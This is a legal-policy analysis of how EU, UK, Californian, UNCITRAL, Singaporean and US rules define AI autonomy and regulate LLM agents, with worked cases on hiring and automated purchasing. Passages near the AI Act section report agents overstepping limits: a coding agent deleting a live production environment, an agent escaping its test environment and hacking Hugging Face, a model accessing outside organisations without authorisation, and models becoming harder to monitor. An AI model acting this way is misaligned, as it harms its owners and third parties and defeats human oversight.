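To count as an AI system under Article 3(1), a product has to run on a machine, and its design must let it work with "varying levels of autonomy". It may also keep adapting once it is in use. Whether its objectives are explicit or implicit, it must infer from its input what output to produce. The output might be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or a piece of content, and it must be able to affect the physical world or a virtual one.

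Most of this wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, which updated its definition in 2023. The OECD defines an AI system by its ability to make inferences and adds in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. That sentence only describes systems that already meet the definition. EU legislators made autonomy a condition by moving it into the definition, but the article does not specify how much is enough.

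Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, requires very little autonomy. A system needs "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to enter every input still meets the requirement if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. An expert system, which draws conclusions from knowledge that specialists encoded, meets it by producing a recommendation.

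"Varying levels" therefore covers every level of autonomy except the very lowest. An email agent meets the threshold whether it asks for approval before sending each message or runs unattended all night. So does a program that suggests wording but changes nothing until the writer accepts. Because both tools and agents have more than the minimum autonomy, the phrase cannot distinguish between them. At most, it separates AI systems from ordinary software.

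Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" be adaptive, which recital 12 explains as being able to learn while in use, but it doesn't have to be. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI therefore doesn't affect whether a system meets the definition.

### Inference does most of the work

Plenty of ordinary software would pass the autonomy test, such as a program that controls where a lift stops without human intervention. The Act excludes such software by also requiring inference, and recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined.

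According to the European Commission, two families of techniques make inference possible. One is machine learning, as in a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. The other consists of logic- and knowledge-based methods, as in early expert systems that suggested a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms. The Commission also describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

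| Excluded software | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month; a dashboard of sales figures |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions with a minimax algorithm |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates a satellite's bandwidth |

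The chess program chooses its moves without human help, so it has at least as much independence as the spam filter. The Commission excludes it because it applies predefined rules instead of learning from data. It is much harder to think of a system that infers its outputs but has no independence. When software infers an output, nobody has specified that output exactly, which is all the autonomy condition requires. The Commission nearly concedes this when it calls inference "key" to bringing about autonomy. Deleting the autonomy condition from Article 3(1) would probably change the classification of very few systems.

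Inference is also an unclear criterion. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based AI techniques, yet excludes minimax, which is a search method. It also excludes some machine learning because a basic statistical rule could match its performance, and treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The developer of a rule-based scheduling program could use the guidelines to argue either that it is an AI system or that it isn't. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

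LLM agents do not raise this difficulty, because they are built around a model produced by machine learning. The definition excludes a hand-written script that looks up Mike's address and sends a fixed message, but includes an LLM agent that does the same job. It also includes an LLM that only summarises documents and cannot send anything, so the definition does not separate automation from agency.

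### The Commission's answer on agents

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help site for the Act, says that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it usually counts as an AI system because it has an interface. The Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models sufficient to cover agents, though it describes its thinking as preliminary.

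Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed defence of this approach in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They see the Act as deliberately leaving "agent" undefined so that it regulates AI systems rather than particular architectures, which spares legislators from rewriting the law whenever the technology changes. They check an agent against each element of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) and find that it meets all of them. They also point out that when one company builds an agent on another's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system around it, and each company is responsible for its own part.

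Some rules already apply to every agent, just as they do to a chatbot with no tools. The European Commission says the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to agents, and developers may have to build in safeguards to comply. An agent that deals with people must also tell them it is AI, among other transparency duties.

The subject is still open. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November 2026 as a possible topic for future advice.

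### Intended purpose decides the heavy duties

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because its provider (broadly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

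"Intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Like SAE's levels for cars, this is a design test, but it uses a wider range of evidence. Because advertising helps define the purpose, a company could not describe one purpose to the regulator and a different one to its customers.

Autonomy has no role in this test. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, the European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether Annex III covers it. Human involvement can help show that a system qualifies for one of four exemptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to finished human work and checks for patterns in past decisions. But a provider cannot get an exemption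 just by requiring a person to approve the results, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

The test works well for a product with a definite job but badly for an agent that can be put to any task, because such an agent has no particular purpose. CFG's *EU AI Act* reports that legislators noticed this problem with systems such as ChatGPT while writing the Act, and decided after intense debate to regulate the underlying models. This decision gave model developers duties but did not settle when a general-purpose system is high-risk.

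The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar, because many providers of general-purpose AI market it for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

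Without this presumption, a developer could sell a general-purpose agent without taking responsibility for any particular use. But the presumption could also make almost any general office assistant high-risk, even one whose customers only use it to book travel. According to Nannini and colleagues, the developer must either restrict the agent's purpose by contract and by technical means, or build for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. Technical restrictions are more convincing than contractual ones, since an employee may never read the contract.

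The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The final guidelines will not be binding either.

### An office agent ranks job applicants

A small company buys an agent that can read its files, calendar and email and do whatever the staff ask. For months it only summarises meetings, which, according to Nannini and colleagues' analysis, triggers nothing beyond transparency duties. Then a manager gives it eighty job applications and asks for the best five. Without any new software or change in settings, the agent scores each applicant and returns a ranked list.

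Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The European Commission gives almost the same example in its draft, a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates", and classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the list. The use would still be high-risk if the manager read all eighty applications afterwards. Scoring people's suitability for a job would normally also count as profiling, which rules out the exemptions.

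Documents written before the manager used the agent largely determine who has to meet the high-risk requirements. If the developer advertised the agent for any office task and did not consistently exclude recruitment, the agent was high-risk from the start. The developer should have met the requirements before selling it, even if no customer ever used it to rank applicants.

If the developer clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, responsibility may pass to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who modifies a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider just by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. The employer would then need a risk management system and technical documentation for an agent whose model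 it probably cannot inspect.

It is less clear that a single request is enough. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. A court could treat a one-off request to rank applicants as misuse, but a standing instruction to rank every applicant as a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

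*Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests the safety of agents, discusses a similar case and concludes that somebody must be the provider of a high-risk system. That conclusion is persuasive for regular use. The study also suggests that the Commission's draft could make all general-purpose models high-risk, because the draft treats AI systems linked in a chain of actions as one system. This goes too far, since the draft treats them as one system only where they together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

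The next day the manager asks the agent to arrange the interviews. Scheduling on its own is exempt as a narrow procedural task, according to the European Commission's list of recruitment examples. If the developer had split the agent into one program that ranks and another that schedules, the two would still be assessed together under the draft guidelines, to stop companies from designing systems to avoid the rules.

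One passage of the draft goes further and denies the exemptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Under a literal reading, a scheduling agent could lose an exemption that an ordinary scheduling program keeps, so being an agent would affect a system's classification. The European Commission probably meant only agents that contribute to a high-risk decision, as it says elsewhere in the draft, but the final version should make this explicit.

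### The dates after the 2026 amendments

If the manager ranked the applicants in December 2026, none of these high-risk duties would apply yet, although data protection rules on automated decisions might. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds the dates that fell in December 2026.

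| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the first prohibitions |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Two new prohibitions; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
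| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The original dates for the high-risk duties were August 2026 and August 2027.

### Where the degree of autonomy matters

Once a system is classed as high-risk, its degree of autonomy affects the human oversight it needs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. A recruitment agent that sends its own rejection letters would need stronger safeguards than one that only suggests a ranking. The Act has no numbered scale of autonomy, so the provider has to judge the level and justify the measures.

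Nannini and colleagues suggest deciding on oversight for each action. The same kind of decision might need approval in one case but not another, depending on the model's confidence and whom the decision affects. This would suit agents better than one rule for the whole system, but an inspector would have to check how the software sorts its actions as well as whether a person can step in.

Article 14 also provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that agents may act too fast for this to help, and that some of their actions cannot be undone. If the recruitment agent has already rejected seventy-five people by email, stopping it won't recall the messages. This is a sound objection to the button, but the provider can also make the agent hold its emails until someone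 approves them. Approval is harder to use with an agent that has to take many small actions quickly, because approving each one would remove the reason for using the agent. The European standards bodies are writing technical standards for oversight, and Gardhouse and Oueslati want them to cover agents explicitly.

Autonomy has a different role for general-purpose models, where it can help determine whether a model faces extra duties. The Act places these duties, which include testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity, on models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says these factors "can be decisive". Providers of designated models must manage the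 risks, and the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists autonomous capabilities and agentic use among the factors they should consider.

Under this capability test, a model's ability to act without people can itself bring additional duties. The test will probably decide few cases, because the most capable models usually pass the training threshold anyway. It matters most for a smaller model that acts unusually well by itself. The Commission would still have to decide which tools to consider, since a model has none until a scaffold provides them. The same model might have access to only a calculator in one product and to a company's email and bank account in another.

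### Self-evolving machines

The EU draws a different line for industrial machines. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The requirement depends on how the software's behaviour develops, regardless of whether anyone is watching the machine.

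A robot arm may use a camera and software to stop when a person comes near. If the software keeps learning in the factory, its behaviour is self-evolving in the ordinary sense. If the maker trained the software beforehand and then froze it, it qualifies only if "self-evolving" includes behaviour that evolved solely during training. A driverless cart that follows fixed rules is outside the category however long it runs unattended. The category could also exclude the many LLM agents that run on a frozen model.

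The 2026 amendments moved machinery largely outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

### Does the Act already cover agents?

In one sense, the Commission is clearly right that the AI Act covers agents. Article 3(1) defines an AI system so broadly that an LLM agent can hardly fall outside it. Because the Act has no legal category of "agent", a developer gains nothing by calling its product an assistant. Legislators had good reason to leave the word out, since researchers and companies cannot agree on what an agent is.

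Critics argue that the rules behind the definition fit agents poorly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw", because an agent finds routes to its objective that nobody programmed.

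If an agent ranks applicants by an unforeseen method, the Act imposes the same duties, because the agent is still ranking applicants. The criticism is stronger when the agent's method leads to a high-risk use that nobody requested. A manager might ask an agent to reduce staffing costs, and the agent might start scoring employees to decide whose hours to cut. Managing workers on the basis of their behaviour is an Annex III use, but neither the developer nor the manager intended it. Article 25 is written for cases where a person or company changed the purpose, and here it is hard to say who did.

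Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. On this view, the Act covers such agents only in the sense that it would keep them off the market once the high-risk duties apply. Supporters of the Act may consider that the right result.

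The critics' best evidence is agents that do damage outside the high-risk areas. Gardhouse and Oueslati report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, which led to a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Coding is not a listed use, and according to Nannini and colleagues' survey of agents, it normally triggers only the Act's transparency duties and possibly duties under product cybersecurity law. A program that only ranks applicants faces far heavier requirements. This difference is defensible if the aim is to protect people from unfair decisions, but it leaves the dangers of independent action mostly to the rules on models.

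The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, is now testing those rules. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Uuk writes that by late November the Commission had asked for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

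*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers quoted by the technology press doubt the rules reach this far. They argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's powers. An exemption makes sense for tests that affect nobody else, because developers need some freedom to test a model before release. It is much harder to justify once the agent has broken into another company's computers.

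## Automated decisions and contracts: how much human involvement counts

Data protection law may already apply to the office agent that ranks eighty job applicants. The test is whether a person really took part in the decision, and the law does not define autonomy. In contract law, when software places an order, a court must decide whose order it was, but it can do so without classifying the software as a tool or an agent.

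### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make alone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, lists three conditions for this right: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person significantly. An organisation can still make such decisions if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary or legislation authorises them.

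The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid, because a bank can have an employee click to approve the result and say that a person decided. Two companies can also split the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant rejected by a lender asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed little and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

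The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract, according to a summary by the law firm Michalsons. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* points out that this was enough even if people at the bank were involved. The Court was worried about a gap in protection, because a lender usually cannot explain how a score was produced, and the agency, which can, would otherwise have owed the applicant no explanation under these rules.

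According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed SCHUFA's scoring.

Under the judgment, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the lender uses it, which the company that produced the score may never see. The score is a decision if a bank follows it almost every time, but only advice if the bank weighs it against payslips and rent records. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is hard to say whether the score would still be a decision if a lender departed from it in a third of cases. The developer of a recruitment agent is in the same position as SCHUFA and would have to ask its customers how often they overrule the agent's ranking of candidates.

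### More than a signature

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics.

The Act also relaxed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now let software make most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them about the decisions, lets them respond and contest the result,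 and provides a human review on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The ICO explains what "meaningful" requires in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision while they can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the authority and discretion to change it
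- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Designing the system does not count, because designers finish their work long before the system assesses any particular person. Entering the data does not count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late. The manager who reviews the record before issuing a warning is meaningfully involved. In another, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. That decision is solely automated because nobody reviews it.

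If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a person, not the software, made the decision in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that designing a system doesn't count as human involvement, since a person wrote the card rule too. The difference is presumably that whoever wrote the card rule knew what would happen to every card, while the people who build a scoring model don't know whom it will reject. A benefits formula with two hundred simple rules would be harder to classify.

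The ICO also separates involvement from intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, "human involvement" happens during the decision and helps determine whether the rules apply, while "human intervention" is a review that someone can request afterwards. Offering this review therefore does not make the original decision any less automated. The codes for ships and weapons use "intervention" differently, to mean acting while the machine is at work.

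For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much looser test. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could open each file but never did.

### Rejecting the red candidates

Hiring provides some of the best evidence on how people treat these opportunities. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand.

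The ICO disagreed in *Meaningful human involvement*, which describes a tool that marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Decisions about the green candidates are not solely automated if the manager reads their answers properly.

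Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in the UK, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, and it relied on people describing their own practices. It is also little help in estimating how many managers wrongly believe they are reviewing applications.

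Experiments can measure the machine's influence more directly. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

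These radiologists had training, authority and the images, which is most of what the ICO asks for, but the suggestion still swayed them. Meaningful involvement in the legal sense shows that someone actually reviewed the decision, but not that the review would catch a mistake.

An inspector can at least check whether a manager reviewed an application. Logs may record whether the manager opened it, for how long, and how often the manager overruled the software's score. Spending two seconds on a four-page application is much better evidence of an inadequate review than a low rate of overruling, which may simply mean that the software is good.

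### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator completed its own rules in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs, health care and similar matters must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

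An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision. The regulator dropped that provision, so the rules don't cover a score that an employee seriously considers, however much it influences the decision.

The table shows how each test would probably treat the manager who rejects red candidates at a glance, supposing that it applied to hiring.

| Law | When a decision counts as automated | Rejection at a glance |
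|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | It rests solely on automated processing, which includes a score that others draw strongly on | Probably automated |
| UK, general rule | No meaningful human involvement | Automated |
| UK, intelligence services | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it | Not automated |
| California | Nobody who understands the output, analyses it and can change the result | Automated |

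### Contracts without a category for autonomous systems

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can carry out actions without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The definition depends on what a system can do, and UNCITRAL included the word "necessary" so that a system would not fall outside it merely because people oversee the system. An online checkout, a share-trading algorithm and an LLM purchasing agent can all qualify.

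The definition covers both deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) accepts that AI systems are different because they can work towards a predefined objective rather than only perform predefined actions, which makes them less predictable. Some people call such systems autonomous, but the drafters avoided the term because it might imply that the systems have an independent will.

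They also wanted to avoid separate contract rules for people and machines. A special category for autonomous systems would have divided the rules further, and a trader would have needed to know what kind of program was placing an order to know which rules applied.

The exact boundary of the definition matters little. A purchasing agent that cannot send anything until its owner approves may not be an automated system under the Model Law. In that case the order is plainly the owner's, and the Model Law would normally treat it as the owner's too.

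Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, along with the nature of the contract and the usual practice in the trade. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. The rule identifies the person behind an action, so that no one can attribute it to the machine instead, but UNCITRAL stresses that it does not settle liability.

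### An order for 10,000 brake pads

Suppose a chain of garages uses an LLM agent to restock brake pads, and usually buys 100 a month from the same wholesaler. One month the wholesaler starts listing the pads in boxes of 100. The agent orders 100 boxes, which is 10,000 pads, and the wholesaler's software accepts the order within a second.

Under the Model Law, the contract is not invalid merely because no human saw the order. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the order counts as the garages' and not the agent's or its developer's. The garages may have a claim against the developer, but that depends on other law.

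Even so, under Article 8, the wholesaler cannot hold the garages to the order if they could not reasonably have expected it and the wholesaler knew or should have known that they did not expect it. Countries can leave this article out when they enact the Model Law.

The first condition is objective. The garages have a good case if the agent had always ordered correctly until then. Their case is weaker if the developer had warned that the agent confuses boxes with single units, or if the agent had made the same mistake in March.

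On the second condition, the wholesaler would find it hard to argue that an order for 10,000 pads looked normal after three years of orders for 100. Nobody at the wholesaler read the order, but the test includes what a reasonable person in its position ought to have known. If the garages were a new customer, 10,000 pads might look like an ordinary bulk purchase, and the garages would probably be bound by the order.

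In a country without Article 8, the court would apply its ordinary law on mistakes, which may produce a different result. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at an exchange. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held that the exchange should not have reversed the trades. That test works for a program with fixed rules. Nobody programmed the garages' agent to order any particular quantity, so a court would have to examine someone else's knowledge, probably that of the person who set it to work. UNCITRAL considered a rule on whose state of mind counts but left the question to judges.

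If a garage employee types too many zeros on the wholesaler's website, an older UN convention on electronic contracts may let the employee withdraw the error. If the employee types the extra zeros into the garages' own agent, neither the convention nor Article 8 fits well, because the convention covers errors made in dealing with the other party's system and UNCITRAL excludes human input errors from Article 8. The garages would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

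### Regulators on agents

The ICO has taken a similar view of responsibility. Its January 2026 report on agentic AI indicates how the regulator is thinking, though it is not formal guidance, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO rejects treating agents as legal entities and holds organisations responsible for how their agents use personal data, even if they try to blame the agent for errors. It also describes a safeguard that would probably have prevented the brake pad purchase, in which an agent can buy things up to a set price but has to ask permission above it.

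The ICO expects agents to increase the number of automated decisions, and it warns that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to cover whatever it might do. In October 2026, Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

The ICO has not yet published the details. Regulations that took effect on May 12, 2026 require it to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). To prepare the code, the ICO asked companies to submit evidence on agents by November 20. The request covers six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller, the organisation responsible for the data (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).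 In mid-November, the ICO still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming (*AdTech 3.0*, 2026).

### Judging after the event

These laws avoid most of the problems that definitions of autonomy cause, because a court can apply them to a spreadsheet formula or an LLM agent without deciding whether either has goals.

Under this approach, the answer often comes late. The rejected candidate has already lost the job, and the brake pads may be on a lorry, before anyone asks what the manager read or what the wholesaler should have noticed. The answer can also differ from one candidate or order to the next, so a developer can't get a product classified once and rely on the result. UK ministers could reduce the uncertainty by using their power under the 2025 Act to specify cases that do or do not involve meaningful human involvement. For example, they could provide that approving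 a rejection without opening the application never counts.

The question of how much human involvement counts may matter less than it seems for agents that make hundreds of decisions an hour. An honest employer will often accept that these decisions are automated and provide the safeguards instead, a choice the ICO expressly offers.

The rules on automated decisions protect people from significant decisions about them, and the Model Law covers the making and performance of contracts. A coding agent that deletes its owner's database probably hasn't made such a decision or made or performed a contract, so neither body of law is likely to apply. A regulator that wants to prevent such accidents needs a rule that applies before the agent starts work.

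## Official frameworks and level scales for LLM agents

The laws on automated decisions and contracts mostly deal with an agent after it has acted. Agencies in Singapore and the United States have started to write guidance on LLM agents that organisations can use beforehand. The guidance is voluntary, so its definitions only determine whom the advice is for. Legislators may still borrow the wording, as the EU did when it took most of its definition of an AI system from the OECD. Researchers have also proposed scales that a future law could use to rank agents.

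### Singapore: what an agent can do and what it decides

The most detailed of these documents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched in January 2026. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

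IMDA sees no consensus on what defines an agent, so its framework lists features that agents "usually" have: some independent planning and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. The current version, 1.5, published in May, adds decision-making. A system could lack one of these features and still be an agent, so the list would make a poor legal test, but this matters little because the framework is voluntary.

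The framework measures an agent's "action-space" and "autonomy" separately. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. A tool might be confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), or it might work inside the company's own systems or on outside services. It might only read data or also change it. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards its goal.

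IMDA changed its definition of action-space from the actions an agent is "permitted to take" in the January version to those it "can take" in the May version. Suppose an agent is meant only to read customer records, but its password also lets it delete them. Deletion is outside its action-space under the January wording and arguably inside it under the May wording, which is closer to a capability test. However, IMDA still states that permissions determine the range of actions, which assumes that someone has set them correctly.

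IMDA's measure of autonomy combines how much an agent's instructions leave to its own judgment with how closely people are involved. An agent following a standard procedure has less to decide. In an illustration of a software engineering agent, IMDA treats human approval at each step "and/or" a fixed procedure as signs of less autonomy. An agent that follows a fixed procedure overnight without supervision could therefore receive the same autonomy rating as one that waits for approval before every action. The unsupervised agent could repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone noticed, so a law using this measure would need to assess the two factors separately.

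Separating action-space from autonomy helps in assessing risk. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that affect the severity of a failure, and autonomy among those that affect its likelihood.

Dayos, a Singapore company, took a similar approach to an agent that handles its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether people could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, need no engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The remaining 10% include security changes and releases of new code to the live system.

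Assigning a single level to the whole Dayos agent would hide these differences. Dayos calls password resets "fully automated", although the employee who asks for a reset confirms the agent's proposal. If a law distinguished between actions with and without human approval, the classification of a reset would depend on whether that employee counted as a human approver.

### The American definitions

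The main US work on agents comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools "to take a range of discretionary actions".

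CAISI limited the request to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and left out chatbots "not orchestrated to act autonomously". This boundary is easier to check than most because an inspector can look at which of an agent's tools can write, send or delete. But it can give odd results. A research agent that reads a company's confidential files and searches the web could give away a trade secret in its search terms. Since it changes neither the files nor the web, it would be outside the request unless the search engine's record of the query counted as a persistent change.

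"Discretionary" is harder to apply. A program might use an LLM to label each email as a complaint or a question, and then send one of two replies that a programmer wrote. The model makes a choice, but it is unclear whether two options count as "a range of discretionary actions".

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents pose new security threats and that existing cybersecurity practices need adapting. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began work on voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and ways to establish an agent's identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues the work on identity.

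The newest official definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It uses the term "SI agents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

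Under the October definition, an SI agent takes in information from its surroundings, acts on them and can "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal". The definition does not require planning or effects on real-world systems, both of which the January text mentioned, so a research agent that changes nothing is still an SI agent. A model with scaffolding is now listed only as something such systems "typically" contain.

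The new name could mislead a court. Giella notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But the definition of an SI agent doesn't require it to be good at anything, so an email agent that keeps writing to the wrong person still qualifies.

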